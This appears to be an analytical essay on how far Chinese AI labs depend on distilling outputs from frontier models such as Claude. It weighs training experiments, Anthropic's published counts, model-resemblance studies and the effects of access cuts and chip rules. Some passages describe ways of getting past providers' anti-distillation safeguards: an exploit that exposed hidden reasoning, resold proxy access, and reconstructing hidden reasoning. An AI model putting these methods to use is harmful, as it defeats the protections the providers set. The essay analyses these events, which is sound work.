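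R1-Zero is the best evidence for this position. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers in the right format, without worked examples, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The base model's pretraining data might have included text from other reasoning models, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment on an Alibaba 7B mathematics model released before o1. That model scored 22.3% after RL, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. RL can therefore create reasoning ability without a teacher, though a small model gains less from it.

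RL also improves student models that have already learned by imitation. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek's 7B student averages about a third of the marks on eight mathematics contests, while Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which was trained with RL after distillation, averages 44%.

The reply is that a better start makes RL cheaper. DeepSeek's RL method shows why. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The method then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

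$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from and the group is wasted. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces a mixed group with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$$

For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of groups are useful. If imitating a stronger model raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of groups are useful, about 35 times as many. But if the success rate is already 30%, nearly every group is useful, so raising the rate further adds almost no useful groups.

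The benefit is therefore concentrated in problems that a model can barely solve. Kim and colleagues' results fit this. Of the test questions that their small model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, 61% stayed in that range after RL and 17% fell to zero successes. RL mainly improved performance on questions the model could already solve more reliably. They also found that distillation could widen the range of problems a model could solve at all, but only when the teacher's answers introduced new knowledge. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that even a short opening written by the teacher significantly helps a student reach the correct answer.

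Millidge accepts that RL needs some initial success but says that getting it is rarely the bottleneck. A developer can also sample many answers, keep the best and train on those, which is slow but works. In Millidge's experience, the harder parts are building a wide range of training tasks that the model can't cheat on and grading its attempts accurately. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% supports the claim about initial success for large, well-trained base models. For a problem with that success rate, 93% of groups would be useful. The claim has less support for small models, since DeepSeek's first attempts at RL on 7B and 16B models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

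The teacher can also take part in the trial-and-error stage. In "on-policy" distillation, the student generates its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report lists a student's AIME 2024 score as 74.4% with this method and 55.0% with ordinary imitation. This weakens the claim that only the student's own search matters. But the method normally needs the teacher's probabilities, which open-weight models provide and commercial ones mostly don't. It therefore lets followers learn more from each other, or from their own larger models, than from a frontier lab.

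Both sides could be right about how RL works and still disagree about how many months distillation saves, because the saving depends on whether a distilled model's head start lasts. In the same study as the Skywork result, RL-trained versions of a 4B Qwen3 model averaged 44.7% after 500 steps and 50.1% after 1,200. At that rate, a model that stayed five points ahead throughout would save about 650 steps, more than half the run. If the model without the head start caught up by step 1,200, the saving would be zero. Giving a distilled copy and an undistilled copy of one model the same long RL run, then checking whether their scores converge, would settle the question, but none of the studies above did this.

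### From small students to a follower's main model

The students in these experiments have between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. R1 has 671 billion. A follower's main model is often about as large as its teacher, which could make the training more or less effective. Larger students learn more from a teacher's outputs, as the R1 results show, but a student close to its teacher's level has less to learn. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their RL-trained model on its own correct answers, its test score fell by 0.4 points.

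DeepSeek built two full-scale reasoning models from the same base. It trained R1-Zero without worked examples and started R1 on several thousand. R1 did much better on a coding test (65.9% against 50.0%), slightly better on AIME and somewhat worse on GPQA. However, R1 also had an additional round of fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the early examples contributed. Few developers could afford to train a flagship model twice to isolate the effect of one part of the training.

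Most of these experiments also test contest mathematics, which is easy to grade. Some gains spread to other subjects. The 920 AIME answers covered no science, yet training on them raised the 32B model's score on GPQA, a science test, by 25 points. CTGT found that DeepSeek V4 Flash censored its answers on sensitive Chinese topics, but a model trained on its finance answers showed no sign of the same censorship. A follower that wants a broad set of abilities probably needs examples for many of them. Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" and notes that training on some teachers' outputs has unexpectedly made students worse. The experiments largely leave out the skills that followers now most want to copy, such as coding with tools over many steps.

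Above all, dependence should be measured against what a developer would do without the leaders, not against an untrained model. Without them, a developer would run more RL, use its own larger models as teachers, or pay people to write solutions. Millidge points out that Western labs already buy such data from companies like Scale, Surge and Mercor, and that China has plenty of experts who could supply it, though at a much higher cost than a model's answers. The right comparison would train the same student on frontier outputs, on outputs from the best available alternative teacher, and with RL on its own attempts, with an equal budget for each.

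Even then, it might be hard to find an alternative teacher developed without any help from the frontier labs. The successful 8B teacher in the summary-writing experiment was itself one of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

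## Records of how much frontier output followers have collected

The frontier labs' logs partly show how much output followers have collected, whereas training experiments show only how much a model can learn from a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic has published counts from its logs. In February 2026 it counted 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is a request and the model's reply). The counts it published in September add up to about 190 million.

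### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide rewards for RL.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the latest model's outputs, though experiments have found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

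In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the following figures. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days.

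| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Hindustan Times describes the total as more than 180 million messages in five months, but Anthropic's counts for three of the labs cover less than three weeks. If DeepSeek had kept up its July pace for three months, it would have collected about 80 million exchanges, more than half as many as Alibaba did.

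The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so we can't add them. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place after May 1, that leaves at least 122 million of the September total for the eight weeks after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before June 5. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

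The true amounts are probably larger, because the counts include only traffic to Claude that Anthropic detected and attributed. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and those conversations would look like ordinary use in Anthropic's logs. The counts also describe a period before Anthropic tightened access, after which collection fell sharply.

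The September report also weakens scaling01's argument that heavy distillers should be weak in cybersecurity, where outputs are harder to collect. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American lab's best model and had Claude grade them. A good cybersecurity score is therefore not a sign that a follower built its model without distillation.

### How far to trust the accusers

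Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, but some of its evidence is specific. Anthropic matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their platforms.

Anthropic also has a lot to gain from the accusations. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. In the June letter, according to Music Business Worldwide, it asked Congress to penalize the labs responsible and close loopholes in chip access. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute to Anthropic's share listing and asks how well the company can defend its lead. The listing gives Anthropic a reason to seek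 government protection, but also a reason not to exaggerate, since investors may pay less for a lead that competitors can copy cheaply.

The US government has gone further than Anthropic. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI in September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can use distillation on a large scale without depending on it.

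Some of the advisory's details are also wrong or hard to reconcile with other evidence. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong.

The advisory also claims that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had only five weeks to do so, between Fable 5's release and K3's announcement. Anthropic mentions a single distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

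Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) notes that the advisory came out shortly before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese leaders. The agencies probably relied partly on the AI companies' own records, which would make the advisory less than fully independent confirmation.

Chinese documents are a better record of how much frontier output followers have collected. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using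 GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

These researchers published their methods and had no reason to invent them. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but their examples are small and mostly concern models that are not their developers' best. They also don't establish how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

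The Chinese response has concentrated on whether distillation is wrong. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that it is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception*, in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that Americans confuse learning from others with theft. The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when Mint published *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

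Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distill other firms' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit of distillation, though refusing to distill might also be a convenient explanation for a weaker model.

Western developers do much the same thing, especially for cheap open-weight models, according to Mint. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that American academics and small developers used to worry about breaking the terms of service, but that nobody took action against them. In July, nearly every major American AI company except Anthropic and Amazon signed a public letter defending distillation as a widely used technique, according to SoylentNews. Anthropic's reports name only Chinese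 labs, so the published counts leave out a large group of followers.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that critics have also called Anthropic hypocritical because it trained its own models on text from the public internet. That may be a fair ethical complaint, but it doesn't affect the counts' accuracy.

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert estimates that the 16.4 million exchanges in the February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax come to about 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so the two labs collected roughly 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and that a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable.

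At the same length per exchange, the 190 million exchanges in the September report would come to about 2–5 trillion tokens, or about 95 to 240 times the Olmo 3 set, though the followers probably trained on far less. A model working as an agent takes many steps, and each request usually repeats the conversation so far. If Anthropic counts every step as an exchange, a single coding task could produce 50 exchanges made up mostly of repeated text.

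Many exchanges never became examples for a model to imitate. Anthropic found that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but may have used others only to serve customers.

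Even so, the followers had plenty of material. If Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would have 1.5 million examples, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

It is harder to tell how much all this text improved the followers' models. In the R1 experiments, 920 answers gave most of the gain, so collecting hundreds of times more text may add little. The effect also depends on what a model already knows. Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, more than 150 times as many, to have had a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for a year, while the model in the 920-answer experiment had not yet learned to reason at length.

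The amount of frontier output a follower collects partly reflects how short of chips it is. A lab can generate and refine training text on its own computers, or it can pay to use someone else's. Interconnects describes commercial models as a way to get more compute for labs that have money but can't buy enough chips. Such a lab might collect billions of tokens from Claude because Claude runs on someone else's hardware, even if a somewhat weaker model would have done the job. The lab would still benefit, but losing Claude might hurt it less than the volume suggests.

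Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Lambert doubts that distillation from Claude was crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities and thinks its effect on the lag would be hard to measure.

### Resemblance between models

Without access to the logs, outsiders can still compare the models. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models "bear a measurable resemblance" to American ones, though the article's text doesn't explain how the resemblance was measured. Researchers have published several measures, whose results don't always agree.

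In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and op-eds. They asked frontier models which lab's model had written each text. The best judges correctly identified the lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight labs. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

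Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Another is that the judges have probably seen much more text from Claude and GPT than from Kimi or Qwen. The same study found that they identify human authors best when they know the author's work well. This explains why the judges fail to recognize Kimi, but not why they take Kimi for Claude and Qwen for GPT.

The judges' mistakes also don't match Anthropic's counts. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but the judges mistake Moonshot's model, not Alibaba's, for Claude. Alibaba mostly wanted reasoning and coding, which might have little effect on how a model writes stories. Anthropic also links the transcripts to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so Alibaba may have trained Qwen3.8 on something else.

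K3's writing resembles Claude's less in other kinds of text. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Berczi and Kim (2026) examined the wording of models' responses to situations where lying would be advantageous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of responses, compared with 11% for K3. K3 used em dashes in 95% of responses, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none.

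Comparing what models do is harder than comparing how they write, because a task can force two models to act alike. Any AI agent working for an airline, for example, has to look up a booking before changing it. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) separates the actions that a task requires from a model's own habits, such as calling a tool unnecessarily. One of its two scores compares the models' wording, and the other compares graphs of their tool calls, in which arrows show how the calls depend on each other.

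*When Agents Look the Same* compared 18 models from eight providers and found that pairs from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher on its graph measure of tool-use similarity than pairs from different families. Kimi K2 Thinking resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did, scoring 82.6% for the tool calls and 94.7% for the dependencies between them. The demands of the task can't easily explain that similarity. But the 5.9-point gap between same-family and cross-family pairs is small, and two labs that reward the same behavior during RL could independently produce similar agents.

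Models can also become alike through the web. People post huge amounts of AI-written text online, and any developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up. A follower's model could then resemble ChatGPT even if the follower had never sent ChatGPT a request.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), an early study, scored models on how similar their answers were to other models' answers, and on how easily manipulative prompts made them contradict their stated identity. Most models showed a high degree of "distillation", though Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao were among the exceptions. But base models, which have had only pretraining, scored higher than models with further training. Followers do most of their deliberate distillation after pretraining, so we would expect base models to score lower if the scores mainly reflected distillation.

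*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Olmo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, far more often than it mentions ChatGPT's rivals. If followers absorbed their style only from the web, they should all drift towards ChatGPT. K3 resembles Claude instead, which suggests that Moonshot trained on an unusual amount of Claude's text, whether it collected that text or bought it.

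### Models that call themselves Claude

Some followers' models give the wrong name when asked to identify themselves. Berczi and Kim asked K3 ten times on July 17, the day after Moonshot announced it, and four times it answered that it was Claude. Three days later it answered "Kimi" every time, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

Berczi and Kim also describe tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which K3 gave the full, dated version names of Claude models as its own. Qwen and GPT models never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because real Claude models never use those version names for themselves, and K3 is very unlikely to have learned them from Claude's answers. The names do appear in code and in the records that accompany each answer, so K3 could have picked them up from public code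 or from Moonshot's records of its requests.

A model can start calling itself Claude without seeing that name in its fine-tuning data. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models, removed any that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on each set. The fine-tuned model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people.

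The likely reason is that the base model had already learned from web text what Claude sounds like, so training it to sound like Claude also led it to use the name. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet's answers in "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

In that experiment, training on Claude's answers made a model 19 times as likely to give the wrong name, so a model that calls itself Claude has quite possibly trained on Claude's text. But readers can infer almost nothing from the name about how much of that text the model trained on. A thousand everyday answers were enough to produce the effect, and Alibaba collected about a thousand exchanges a minute. A developer can also train the mistake away, so a correct name doesn't prove that a model is independent of Claude.

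Frontier models also misidentify themselves. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* notes that Claude sometimes claims to be Qwen or DeepSeek, but few people would take this as evidence that Anthropic depends on the developers of those models.

A model trained on another model's answers can also adopt that model's name without adopting much else from it. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40% of the time. But all five of its answers about Taiwan still described it as an inalienable part of China, while all five of Claude's answers hedged.

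## What happened when access to frontier models was cut

Researchers can use logs and resemblance tests to detect that a follower used frontier outputs, but not to tell how well it would have done without them. They get a chance to find out when a follower loses access. If it depended heavily on those outputs, it should slow down, while followers that never used them carry on as before. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, because an event outside the researchers' control affects some groups differently from others.

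Three events in the second half of 2026 could count as cuts in access to frontier models. ByteDance's founder ruled out distillation in July, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, and by October Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much harder to distill.

### How soon an effect could appear

Losing access doesn't harm a model already trained on frontier outputs, so a follower should slow down only after roughly one training cycle, whose length depends on the type of release. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that measures against distillation should affect intermediate releases first, because such measures interfere with post-training. Flagships need large new pretraining runs, which depend more on chips. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and the update K3.1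 Pro came three months after K3. If those intervals are typical, a cut in early October would start to affect updates around the end of the year and flagships during 2027.

The observed lag can also grow by at most one month per month, even if a follower stops improving altogether, unless someone changes the measure. A cut at the beginning of October could therefore have added at most two months by early December.

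The real effect would probably be smaller. In the earlier example, a follower is six months behind a frontier that gains 2 points a month, and four months of its dependence come from outputs. If losing those outputs halves its speed to 1 point a month, its lag grows by half a month per month, reaching seven months after two months and ten after eight. Since estimates of a single model's lag can differ by half a year, nobody could reliably detect one extra month.

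### ByteDance's refusal to distill

In July 2026, Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's AI lab, Seed, not to improve its models by distilling rival systems, even if that meant giving up some short-term gains, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. As paraphrased by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang argued that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead.

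However, July is a poor starting date for the experiment, because *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) dates the policy to 2023. The newsletter AI Under Heaven adds that the 2023 rule covered closed-weight models, that ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products before then, and that Zhang has now ruled out every outside model. If so, the July change affects only open-weight models. According to UDN's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*, ByteDance strictly forbids distilling open-weight models and enforces the rule with API checks. Even that ban is uncertain, because TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

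There is also very little evidence from afterward to compare. ByteDance's most recent flagship language model appears to be Seed 2.1. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports its release on June 23, which was before Zhang spoke. Since then, Moonshot has released K3 and K3.1 Pro, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, and Alibaba has released Qwen 4.

ByteDance has had other reasons to release less. DoNews' *字节Seed* (2026) reports that more than 70 people left Seed in about a year, that ByteDance reorganized the lab in August, and that it was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* reports that Zhou Chang, one of Seed's leaders, left in November after a dispute over technical direction. A lab changing its managers and preparing a much larger model might release little for half a year regardless of its policy on distillation.

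The longer comparison, from 2023 onwards, is more useful. In March 2026, after more than two years under the closed-model ban, ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena, a ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the model 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would win

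$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}}\approx 56\%$$

of the votes between them. At that point, a lab that says it does not distill closed models was doing at least as well on this measure as the Chinese labs that did. That is awkward for anyone who thinks distillation explains most of China's progress.

This is limited evidence, because ByteDance could still learn from open-weight models whose developers had distilled Claude. Arena also rewards answers that people like in conversation, and ByteDance has plenty of information about what people like from Doubao, its chatbot with over 100 million daily users.

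By August several smaller rivals had overtaken ByteDance, including labs that Anthropic had accused, according to Stan. UDN reports that Seed employees consider the refusal to distill one reason. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Anthropic's largest counts come from May to July. ByteDance's weakness in software engineering is also consistent with it, because software engineering is a large part of what other followers collected from Claude. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* reports, from ByteDance's own figures, that Seed 2.0 reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming contests but scored 46.9% on a hard software engineering test, against 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

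So refusing closed-model outputs seems to have hurt ByteDance little until spring 2026 and more after that, though nobody has measured how much, and the departures from Seed may account for some of it. Refusing them would probably hurt a start-up more. ByteDance has large stocks of Nvidia chips and other businesses to pay for them, so it can do more reinforcement learning of its own.

### The autumn countermeasures

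Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, but an exploit that came to light in August was letting Chinese firms read it. According to Hindustan Times, both companies moved to close the exploit and improved their detection of distillation campaigns. Anthropic also began charging for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. In October, Anthropic said the new measures had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90–99%, but might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI, quoted by ChinaTalk, said the success rate of testers trying to recover hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to less than 1%.

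OpenAI's figure is the success rate of one kind of attack, not the amount of text that followers collect. Anthropic's figure is an amount, but it includes only what Anthropic detects, and Anthropic can't tell from its logs whether a distiller has stopped or has learned to hide.

Even if Anthropic's figure is right, followers may still get a lot. One to ten percent of the 190 million exchanges in the September report is about 2–19 million, and the top of that range is higher than the total Anthropic reported in February. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods.

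Followers also have ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese gray market that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, where some resellers also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

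For coding, followers may not need the hidden reasoning. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer has to see the command. A follower can record these actions, check the resulting code by running it, and use both in its own training. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new methods.

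The best evidence that the safeguards have slowed anyone comes from Reuters' anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards. Another said they had also slowed Moonshot. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

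I give the Zhipu account some weight because it concerns a specific model and date. But it comes from one person and is qualified by the word "partly". GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a first attempt at that size could easily run late.

According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because Claude and GPT outputs have become so hard to get. Moonshot evidently still wants frontier outputs enough to look for another supplier. The cutoff therefore tests the loss of two suppliers, not the loss of all frontier outputs. In the training experiments, the strongest model was often not the best teacher, so switching might do Moonshot little harm. If Moonshot keeps its pace, we will not know whether it could have done so without any frontier teacher.

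### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November instead.

Followers could still query GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so they lost nothing immediately. The pause could only slow them later, by delaying the next model they wanted to learn from. Followers do care about new models; Anthropic saw MiniMax switch much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

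If a mid-November release replaced an October one, a follower that learned only from OpenAI would lose between two and six weeks. Real followers also had Claude and Gemini, so they would have lost less. No current benchmark can detect a change that small. A useful test would need several frontier labs to hold back their models for months.

### The gap in early December

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, a gap of 18 points. This gap is not directly comparable with the one in the summer, when K3 seemed to have almost caught up, because the index changed in between.

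Artificial Analysis replaced two of the tests in September and released version 5.0, with a different mix of tests, around the start of November. Models that had not changed lost points.

| Model | Earlier score | Score in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (October, version 4.3.2) | 47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 (August) | 20 |

The October score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and the August one from Willison (2026). Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. The 18-point gap on the new version is real, but we can't infer from it whether the gap has grown since summer.

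The frontier also advanced. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, which may describe the gap before Fable 5.2 came out. If so, about a third of the 18-point gap came from a single new American model. A lag measured in months is less sensitive to a new release, because Fable 5.2 did not change the date on which the frontier passed K3.1 Pro's level.

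K3.1 Pro lagged the frontier by roughly as many months as K3 had. Moonshot launched it on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. Raschka's method gives a lag of 52 days at launch and 64 days when the weights were published. K3's lag was about 45 days on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. The one-week difference between K3's lag and K3.1 Pro's lag at launch isn't meaningful, because the two figures use different indexes, but there was at least no sudden increase in the lag.

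But we can learn almost nothing about the safeguards from K3.1 Pro. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes it as an upgrade of K3 that used much more computing power for post-training. Moonshot released it within weeks of the crackdown, so the company could have collected most of the training data beforehand. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on November 23, also builds on an existing model.

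Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that the lag could grow to as much as nine months if the crackdown works. If the lag was three to six months in early October, as the article assumes, it could not have reached nine months before January, even if every Chinese lab had stopped work then. Anyone who reports nine months in December is using a harsher measure, such as the private benchmarks on which open-weight models were already 8–10 months behind in spring.

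### Chips or distillation

Chinese labs also began losing access to chips in the same weeks, which is the more serious problem. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centers outside the United States to get a license before renting Chinese companies advanced computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s. It also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the chip rule and the limits on distillation together amount to a short-term "total lockdown", according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

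Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Some effects came sooner. The Business Times reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

The delays that labs now expect are mostly due to chips. Moonshot thinks the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing power, which would push Kimi K4 to around the middle of 2027. Because average lag includes the wait between releases, a twelve-month interval would add three months (half the increase) to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce this. None of the added lag would come from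 losing access to frontier models' outputs.

The dates make GLM-5.5's delay easier to interpret. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November. The rule took effect on November 19 and exempts existing rentals until February, so it can hardly explain most of that delay. It could explain the further delay, to the first quarter of 2027 or later, that one of Reuters' sources now expects.

We can separate the two causes only by looking at labs that lost one kind of access but not the other. The table combines Anthropic's counts with reports from VOA, Mint and The Business Times about chips and delays.

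| Lab | In Anthropic's counts? | Source of chips | Reported by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yes | Rents, preferably overseas | Slower development; K4 may slip to mid-2027 |
| Zhipu | Yes | Working with Huawei on training systems | GLM-5.5 missed its November date |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Working with Huawei on training systems | Reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning |
| Alibaba | Yes | Overseas rentals, Nvidia stockpile, own chips | Computing shortage could worsen for two years |
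| Tencent | No | Overseas rentals, Nvidia stockpile | Slower training and delayed updates for its Hunyuan models |
| ByteDance | No | Overseas rentals, Nvidia stockpile | Leadership change; no new flagship since June |

Tencent comes closest to having lost only chips. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Tencent does not appear in Anthropic's counts, so a delayed release is not enough to show that a lab depended on distillation. DeepSeek and Zhipu come closest to having lost only model access, because they have a head start in moving to domestic hardware. But they still use some Nvidia chips, so neither is a pure example.

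The comparison works by subtraction. Suppose that losing frontier outputs adds $d$ months to a lab's lag, losing rented chips adds $c$, and anything that affects every lab, such as a new set of tests, adds $s$. Then

$$\underbrace{(s+d+c)}_{\text{lost both}}-\underbrace{(s+c)}_{\text{lost chips only}}=d$$

If Moonshot's lag had grown by seven months by late 2027 and Tencent's by four, the estimate of $d$ would be three months. Tencent has a stockpile and Moonshot does not, so $c$ is probably larger for Moonshot, which would make the estimate too high. Another error lowers the estimate, because labs that are short of chips gain less from distillation and so lose less without it.

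Comparing Western followers with each other might give a clearer answer, since the chip rule does not restrict them. Some of them trained on frontier outputs, and the measures that hide reasoning apply to them too. If those developers slow down relative to Western developers that always obeyed the terms of service, the chip rule can't be the reason. But it is hard to find out which ones trained on frontier outputs, because Anthropic's reports name only Chinese labs.

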